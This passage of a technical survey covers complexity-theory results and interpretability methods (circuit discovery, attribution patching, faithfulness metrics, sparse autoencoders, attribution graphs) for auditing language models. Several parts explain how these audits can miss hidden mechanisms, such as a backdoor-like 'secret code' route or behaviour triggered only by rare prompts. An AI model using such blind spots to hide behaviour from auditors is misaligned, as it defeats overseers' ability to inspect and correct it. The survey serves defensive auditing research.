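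2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The hypothesis was that the exponent had to be at least a fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would fall to half of n only at n = 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. The real constants are worse, and Szeider found that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

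Both companies published proofs in Lean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal version has (log log n)² in place of log log n, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that volunteers re-ran both proofs with independent checkers. Neither company had formalised the step from its own model of a computer to a standard one, but outside researchers did so in early November.

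Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are organising a public examination with Ryan Williams. They had given no verdict by November 7. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, by the journalist 许 (2026), describes plans for a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. The result no longer depends only on the companies' papers. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted a separate, self-contained 18-page proof.

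### What the refutation means for circuit searches

The new algorithms don't speed up NP problems in general. Computational Complexity explains that they give no improvement on problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Circuit search has the same difficulty. A model with ten million neurons has 2^(10^7) sets of neurons to try, but a formula encoding the model's arithmetic would have over 10^12 variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound for that formula would be about 2^(8.4 × 10^11) steps. Exhaustive search over the neurons would be far faster, though still impossible.

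Connectivity can be a further obstacle. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the natural formula for requiring a solution to be connected uses on the order of n log n variables. With that many variables, the paper's new algorithms no longer give subexponential time. Adolfi and colleagues define sufficient circuits as connected from end to end, so a search that enforced this directly could have the same problem.

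The refutation does remove some lower bounds, including the bound of roughly n^k steps for finding k mutually connected nodes. That bound also applied to circuits, because the clique construction turns a search for nine mutually connected nodes into a search for a circuit of 47 neurons. More generally, it implied that the exponent in the running time of a search for circuits of s neurons grows at least in proportion to √s. This may still be true, but it no longer follows from the hypothesis.

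Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 assumption that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds L^c for every such c.

The assumption also implies lower bounds for other problems. If a translation turns a formula of size s into an instance of size about s^b, then under the assumption, solving such instances must take more than 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps, where L is the size of the instance and ε is any positive constant. The standard translation turns a formula with m clauses into a clique question on a graph with 3m nodes and up to about 4.5m² edges. The clique construction then turns this graph into a network with on the order of m² neurons, so b = 2.

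For ten million neurons, if we ignore constants, the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that an exact search would take about 2^(√(10^7)), or 10^952, steps in the worst case. The Satisfiability Hypothesis with ε = 0.01 suggests about 10^810. An auditor could not carry out either search.

### W[1]-hardness after the refutation

The refutation removed one of the main reasons to believe FPT ≠ W[1], the conjecture that no fixed-parameter method can find cliques. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains why it does not disprove the conjecture. One version of the hypothesis was equivalent to the claim that M[1], a class contained in W[1], has problems with no fixed-parameter method. That claim is now false, but W[1] may be larger than M[1] and still contain such problems.

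Clique questions are also awkward to encode for the new SAT algorithms, which require clauses of a fixed maximum length. Choosing ten nodes out of ten million takes only 240 yes-or-no variables, 24 for each chosen node. But forbidding an unconnected pair takes clauses of up to 48 terms, and these get longer as the graph grows. Splitting them into short clauses adds new variables for each forbidden pair, and ten million nodes form 5 × 10^13 pairs.

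Molter has already recovered many of the old lower bounds from this conjecture and proved seven new ones. Szeider has proposed a stronger replacement that concerns graphs whose nodes form a k × k grid. The task is to choose one node from each row so that all the chosen nodes are connected to one another, and the hypothesis is that no method is much faster than trying all k^k choices. This would imply FPT ≠ W[1] and restore the lost n^k bound for cliques. But the failure of such a widely trusted assumption is a reason to be somewhat less confident in its replacements.

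The refutation also affects estimates of how much computation it takes to run a model, and therefore to test a circuit. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines whether computing all of a transformer's attention heads together can be faster than computing them one at a time. For L layers of H heads and an input of N tokens, it proves that about L · H · N² steps are necessary when each token's list of activations is short. The proof assumes either the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis or a weaker hypothesis about finding certain triples of vectors. The refutation disproves the strong hypothesis along with the ordinary one, but not the weaker hypothesis about triples, so the bound now depends on that one. For much longer lists of activations, the paper proves another bound that needs neither hypothesis.

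### Savings of a thousandth in the exponent

The other two refutations concern problems that already had polynomial-time methods. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. The simple method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent by any fixed amount. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two nodes of a graph with n nodes, and the hypothesis was that the exponent could not fall below 3.

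Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, gives the new exponents as 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Both results came from Anthropic, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote them up. Gasarch notes that of four favourite assumptions, only the Unique Games Conjecture did well that month, and it has now been proved.

The practical gain is tiny. For a list of 10^12 numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.02, so the new method would take about 2% fewer steps if its constant factors were no worse. A quadratic computation of that size takes one AI chip 32 years, and the new method would save about eight months. The number of steps would halve only if the list had 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376. For shortest paths between ten million neurons, a cubic method takes 10^21 steps, or about 12 days on one chip, and the new exponent would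 save about two hours. The new methods' constant factors would probably cancel out these gains.

The hardness results for cuts and circuits don't depend on either hypothesis. The hypotheses matter to an auditor as a warning about estimates of computing time. Exponents that researchers had treated as fixed for decades turned out to be slightly too high, and later improvements could be larger. Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that 3SUM can't be solved in less than n^1.5 time, or shortest paths in less than about n^2.5. If a method reached n^1.5 for a problem with 10^12 items, one chip could finish in 17 minutes instead of the 32 years needed at n^2.

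### What would show that trained networks are easy

The most direct evidence would come from trained networks small enough for researchers to find the smallest circuits exactly. Hadad and colleagues' digit classifier, with 34 searchable neurons, already provides a little of this evidence. Repeating the test with 50, 100, 200 and 400 parts could show how the time for an exact solution grows. Each doubling would multiply the number of steps by eight if growth is cubic, but would roughly square it if growth is exponential, so that a thousand steps become a million and then 10^12.

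Running the same tests on networks with shuffled weights would show whether training makes the search easier. Including some clique networks would check that the networks aren't too small to be difficult for the solver.

An explanation would be more useful than a growth curve, because curves from small networks may not hold at frontier scale. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for properties of networks that stay small in practice and that a fixed-parameter method can exploit. Depth and circuit size don't work, but something like the backdoors in SAT might. If fixing the status of 20 components always left an easy problem, there would be only about a million cases to try. Researchers would have to measure how many components need fixing in models of increasing size and show that the number hardly grows.

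To rule behaviours out, auditors would need a verifier whose bounds stay tight as models grow. Either the number of neurons that the verifier can't prove to be always on or always off would have to stay small, or the verifier would need another way to keep its bounds tight. Evidence about smallest circuits would not settle whether this is possible. The certificates for language models so far are evidence against it, because their proven error limits became looser in deeper layers.

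## What do fast circuit-finding methods cost, and how faithful are their circuits?

Researchers use fast heuristics to find circuits in language models, then measure how well each circuit imitates the model. They rarely try to find the smallest circuit. A common test task is indirect object identification, in which a model reads something like "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed a key to" and should continue with "Anna".

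Most of this work treats attention heads and perceptron blocks as the nodes of a graph. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so every component connects to every later one. A connection into a head counts as three edges because a head has three separate inputs. Counted this way, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). The edge count grows with the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges, and a model with 100 layers of 100 heads would have about 150 million.

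### Removing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which automates circuit-finding work that researchers had done by hand. It needs pairs of prompts, each made up of an ordinary prompt and a corrupted one that has the same form but doesn't call for the same answer, for instance because it contains three different names instead of repeating one.

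ACDC works backwards through the graph one edge at a time, replacing each edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt and running the model. It then uses the KL divergence to measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge out of the circuit.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the threshold τ limits only how much each deletion can raise the divergence, not the total increase. With τ = 0.004, 30,000 deletions could in principle raise it by almost 120, so an auditor has to test the finished circuit as a whole.

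ACDC needs about one run per edge for each prompt pair, and the runs must be done in sequence because each test depends on the earlier deletions.

### Scoring every edge at once

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

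(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂v,

where z_u is u's output on the ordinary prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is a measure of the model's behaviour. The gradient ∂L/∂v gives the rate at which L changes with v's input. The score is therefore the size of the change multiplied by the slope. Two forward passes supply the outputs and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, ignoring signs.

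The table shows estimates for a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights and a million edges, where an auditor uses 100 prompt pairs of 20 tokens each. The estimates assume that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes and that the chip runs at 10^15 operations a second. The last row is for a variant that averages gradients at five points.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Total steps | Time on one chip |
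|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each edge | 1,000,000 forward | 1.6 × 10^19 | 4.4 hours |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 6.4 × 10^13 | 0.06 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 7 forward, 5 backward | 2.7 × 10^14 | 0.3 seconds |

Real programs run well below peak speed, but the ratios are still informative, and they grow with model size. For a model with 10^12 weights and 150 million edges, testing each edge on the same number of prompts would take one chip over nine years. Attribution patching would take about eight seconds for the passes and perhaps another eight to multiply out the scores.

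Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues found that its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects in a small model that completes descriptions of computer code. Even so, attribution patching recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

### How a gradient can miss an important edge

Attribution patching can fail completely when a unit is saturated, meaning a stronger input no longer changes its output. Suppose a unit outputs the smaller of 1 and e, where e is the value an edge delivers. On the ordinary prompt e is 3, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the edge is decisive. But the output is flat around e = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the edge's attribution score is (0 − 3) · 0 = 0.

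Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the slope at m points between the corrupted and ordinary prompts:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂v.

They use m = 5. If we move e itself through 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is still too small in magnitude, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

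Their method blends the prompts at the model's input, so all edges share the same five runs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also tests a version that blends activations inside the model, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of layers. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that another variant, which uses a curved path between the prompts, takes about twice as much compute as the straight one.

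Many attribution patching errors arise in the layers after the patched component. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the curvature of a component's own activation function hardly predicted the error, because most of the error came from the response of the rest of the network. In GPT-2 small, one head that recognises repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on indirect object identification, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so an auditor who examined only the 20 top-ranked heads would have missed it.

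Zhang and Wang add a second-order term:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the component's activation, g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives. The correction moved the head up to 12th place. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average error for the five most important heads on the same task from 20% to 8% of the range of true effects, and applying it in five smaller steps lowered the error to 3.5%. On a factual recall task, five steps only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. A single correction would also fail on the saturated unit above, because the curvature there is zero too.

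More precise estimates take more compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients separately for each head takes about 25 GPU-days per task at 8 billion parameters. Their single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

Measuring effects one edge at a time can mislead even when the measurements are exact. If the payment network receives a payment with a valid card, enough funds and the full secret code, neurons A and B are each enough for approval, so removing either one alone changes nothing and both score zero. ACDC would keep whichever it tested last. If it tested B first, the circuit would contain only the ordinary route to approval, and the auditor would see no sign of the secret code.

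### Replacing interventions with regression

CircuitLasso avoids patching altogether. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, run the model on a set of examples, record the activations and predict each activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones. If X holds the recorded activations and A the unknown coefficients, the method minimises

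‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term measures the prediction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Each nonzero coefficient is an edge. The model runs forward only once per example, and the rest is regression.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers whose true circuits are known. On average, its circuits had 3.2 missing or wrongly added edges, compared with 3.0 for integrated gradients and 3.6 for plain attribution patching. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per circuit, while integrated gradients took 49 and attribution patching took 34.

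In a large model, the regression becomes the most compute-intensive part of the method. With 100 recorded locations of 20,000 activations each, A has about 2 × 10^12 coefficients, which is more than the number of weights in a model with 10^12. Fitting them to 10,000 examples over 100 rounds of optimisation would take about 2 × 10^18 steps, or roughly half an hour on one chip at peak speed. Yin and colleagues used the method on Gemma-2-9B, but only to rank learned features at a single layer.

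Regression also can't distinguish a feature that influences another from one that merely occurs alongside it. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues attribute this link to the two often appearing in the same sentences. An auditor would still have to patch the important edges to check that they affect the output.

### How researchers score fidelity

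The usual score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right answer. Let m be the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that every component is patched. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, then f is 0.75. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that favour the wrong answer.

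A method can produce circuits of any size, so Mueller and colleagues plot f against the share of edges kept. Their circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve, and higher is better. Their circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. CMD is more relevant to an auditor who wants an accurate description. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, integrated gradients reached a CPR of 3.20, so the circuits on average preferred the right answer about three times as strongly as the model did.

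Small circuits have little effect on either area. If every circuit with up to 1% of the edges scored 0 and every circuit with 2% or more scored 1, the CMD would still be nearly perfect, at about 0.015. But 1% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B is around 10,000, so a CMD that good doesn't establish that a circuit small enough for a person to study is faithful.

### Why the choice of patching matters

Researchers can replace activations outside a circuit with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, and each choice defines a different task for the circuit. For example, the ordinary payment (1, 1, 0, 0) has a valid card (x1) and enough funds (x2). If everything outside the circuit takes its value from (1, 0, 0, 0), a payment with no funds, then x2, A and the output neuron are enough to approve the ordinary payment. The circuit doesn't need x1 because its value is 1 in both payments. If the outside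 values are zero, the circuit refuses the payment unless it includes x1.

The effect is large in language models too. Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching on GPT-2 small for the indirect object task, using three kinds of replacement value. The CMD was 0.03 with values from a counterfactual prompt, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with values optimised to do the least damage. They evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual patching, which favours circuits found the same way.

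ACDC sometimes works better when it replaces activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues found that it did poorly on two tiny transformers with known algorithms when it used values from other inputs, but it recovered one of the circuits perfectly with zeros. But in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2 small at the same threshold, and zeros produced larger, slightly less accurate circuits. These had 2,195 edges on average, compared with 353 when ACDC used values from corrupted prompts.

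Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier works and found that no two used the same procedure. The procedures differed, for example, in whether they patched nodes or edges, and whether they patched every token or only some. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of search methods. A developer who reports that a circuit is "90% faithful" should therefore also report the patching procedure and the prompts.

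### Which methods lead

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, Mueller and colleagues) fixes these choices so that methods can be compared. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added results from three more teams. The table gives CMD scores, where lower is better. The first four columns cover indirect object identification, and the last two show Llama's scores on simple multiple-choice questions about colours and on hard school science questions.

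| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama, colours | Llama, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
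| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average in the original benchmark. A later team's method, stable-edge selection, starts with integrated-gradients scores, recalculates them on resampled data and discards edges whose scores change sign. It matched or beat the older methods on several tasks but did badly on the colour questions with Llama. Another team averaged the scores of several methods and got the best CPR on the indirect object task with GPT-2, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on the inputs. That team tested only the two smallest models.

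Exact patching was too slow to run on the two larger models, and its poor score on Qwen shows that removing the approximation error isn't enough to guarantee a good score. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they could not run enough examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model in the benchmark, is less than a hundredth the size of a model with 10^12 weights. Yin and colleagues cite a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent and has been applied to a model with 13 billion parameters. Attribution patching needs only a few passes, so compute doesn't explain why nobody has published benchmark scores for much larger models. The benchmark's tasks may be a bigger limitation, because each has a known right answer and a natural counterfactual prompt, and an auditor looking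 for deception may have neither.

### Whether circuits transfer to other versions of a task

A circuit can score well on the prompts that produced it and fail on slightly different ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. For each variant, they used integrated gradients to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the circuit on related variants.

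Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 comparisons. Only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One task is to identify what a particular box contains, given a list of objects in boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

Results for arithmetic are similar. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* examines how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of one to eight digits. Across the 64 combinations of lengths, the importance of the model's edges followed about five patterns. The pattern differed depending on whether the first or second number was longer, and swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

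A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on box questions, and the one found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of these separate circuits.

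As a remedy, Rai and colleagues grouped examples with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. This grouping completely separated the different tasks and also separated the variants in the seven cases where neither circuit transferred. In the other cases, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

Averaging is a particular problem for an auditor looking for rare behaviour. If an edge matters on only one prompt in 1,000, averaging over all prompts divides its score by 1,000. Grouping could help only if the sample includes enough triggering prompts to form a group.

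### Several circuits for one behaviour

The search can also return very different circuits for the same prompts. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to learn a circuit for GPT-2 small's indirect object task, setting all removed edges to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

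Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Even without the penalty, circuits found from different random starting points had only 20 edges in common.

The circuits differ partly because of how success is measured. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one, so a circuit could succeed even if it changed every other prediction. Using another search method, they compared a similar task-specific objective with one that required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for all words. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% with the task-specific objective and 34% with the stricter one. A stricter measure therefore narrows the range of possible circuits, but not to a single one.

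Two circuits that each work alone may not be able to back each other up. Removing either of two nearly separate circuits from the full model lowered its accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, even though most of the other circuit's edges remained. The search had explicitly rewarded circuits whose removal disabled the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also found a chain of three edges that solved the task 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so an auditor who tested one edge at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%.

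An auditor therefore can't rule out a component's involvement just because one faithful circuit omits it. A gradient-based search takes little compute, so the auditor can look for alternative circuits by repeating it with different prompts, starting points and patching methods, and by penalising overlap between circuits. To claim that removing a circuit disables a harmful behaviour, the auditor needs to test this directly on the full model with new prompts and, ideally, try to restore the behaviour by further training.

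## Can a whole large model be rewritten in simpler parts, and what is lost?

The circuits in the previous section mostly consist of whole attention heads and perceptron blocks, and each head or block can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. Researchers rewrite a model's activations or weights in new units to get parts with clearer meanings. They can also train a model whose original units are simple enough to interpret.

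### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for sparse dictionary learning, and each one rebuilds the activations at a single point in a model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe Google's open collection of these tools. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The function σ sets weak readings to zero. In the version that McDougall and colleagues use, called JumpReLU, each feature has its own threshold, which training adjusts. The basic training objective is to minimise

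‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one.

An autoencoder describes what information is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computes it. A transcoder predicts a perceptron block's output from the block's input, so it can take the block's place. Its error term is ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the block's output and ŷ is the prediction. Some transcoders also include a linear map from input to output, so the features describe only what a linear map can't. McDougall and colleagues found that adding this map lowers the error for a given number of active features.

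### Why training doesn't find the best dictionary

*On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proved that it is NP-hard to find the dictionary that represents a given set of signals as sparsely as possible. Even getting within large factors of the best sparsity is hard. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gave a second hardness proof by translating the densest-cut problem on graphs into dictionary learning.

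Even with a fixed dictionary, finding the fewest features that represent a signal is NP-hard in general. An autoencoder avoids this search because its encoder chooses the active features with a single matrix multiplication. Gradient descent trains the encoder and the dictionary together. The result is not guaranteed to be close to the sparsest dictionary, and two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Razaviyayn and colleagues could guarantee only that their own algorithms approach a stationary point, where small changes no longer lower the loss to first order, so a much better dictionary may still exist.

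The dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one an auditor wants either. The first section's example stored three features in two neurons, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with thresholds of zero can use these three directions to both read and rebuild the activations. It reads 0.5 for each of the two features present and rebuilds the activations as (0.25, 0.43), with a loss of 0.25 + 2λ.

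Suppose the dictionary has a fourth feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87), and every threshold is 0.7. For the same activations, only the fourth feature is active and the reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just λ. Each original feature still works when it occurs alone. The loss therefore favors a compound feature that hides two separate ones. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have seen such compounds in toy models, and list whether they also occur in real dictionaries as an open problem.

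### The largest models with dictionaries

Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, is the largest model in these releases with a dictionary for at least one layer. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire recorded one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens. This took about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, and the compressed data filled about 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning. Goodfire had earlier released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

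Open releases that cover every layer exist only for much smaller models. Gemma Scope 2 has autoencoders and transcoders for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has autoencoders for all layers of seven Qwen models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders have features that can contribute to the output of several layers, and their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. For this reason, Gemma Scope 2 includes complete ones only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

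Full coverage takes a lot of compute and storage even for models of this size. The first *Gemma Scope* (2024) had more than 400 autoencoders in its main release, for models of up to 27 billion parameters, and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the project saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. Endigest's automated summary of the Gemma Scope 2 announcement gives about 110 petabytes for that release.

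Published reconstruction errors are hard to compare because some activations are far larger than the rest, and the error depends on how these are handled. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations without specifying the exact cutoff.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer.

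The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the multilayer perceptron (MLP) outputs at that layer and all later ones.

Swapping the perceptron blocks for these predictions gives a replacement model. Its attention heads work as before, but an error in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, so errors can build up.

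To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They add a fixed error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is, because the error terms make up any difference.

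With all this fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a constant weight. These products are the edges of the graph. If a feature receives 3 from one feature, −1 from another and 1 from an error term, its total before the threshold is 3. An error term has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace its contribution further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the inputs to each node and scale them to add up to 1. The three inputs above become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence. The default settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves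 a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Once the transcoder exists, tracing a prompt takes little compute, about one backward pass for each active feature. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 4,700 passes. For a model with 10^12 weights, those passes would take one AI chip about three minutes at its peak rate.

### How much of the model the graphs capture

Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

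The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token. The larger model was harder to rewrite, even though its transcoder had three times as many features.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph avoids error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. If a path has three steps and errors supply 20% of the input at each one, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8³, or 0.51. On one example prompt, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and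 0.37.

Pruning makes a graph easier for an auditor to read but lowers these scores further. For another prompt, the graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default settings.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers at several organisations have since reproduced and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Later scores are similar on easy cases. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which groups features automatically, reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two circuits about capital cities.

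### What attribution graphs miss

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the important step of finding the word that followed "Aunt" last time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the letter of the correct option, but not how the model determined that this option was correct.

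Error terms can also hide all of the computation that researchers want to explain. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Unusual prompts like this one may matter most to an auditor, and few of them appear in a transcoder's training data.

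Features can be too narrow as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders had narrower features, so adding features to reduce the error can make a general mechanism harder to recognise.

More fundamentally, a transcoder can predict the right outputs using a different computation from the model's. Suppose a model computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) in one layer, then adds x3, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. The result is 1 only if all three inputs are 1. A single feature that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) gives the same result for all eight combinations of 0s and 1s, but it skips the intermediate step that combines x1 and x2. The sparsity penalty favours this shorter version because it uses fewer features.

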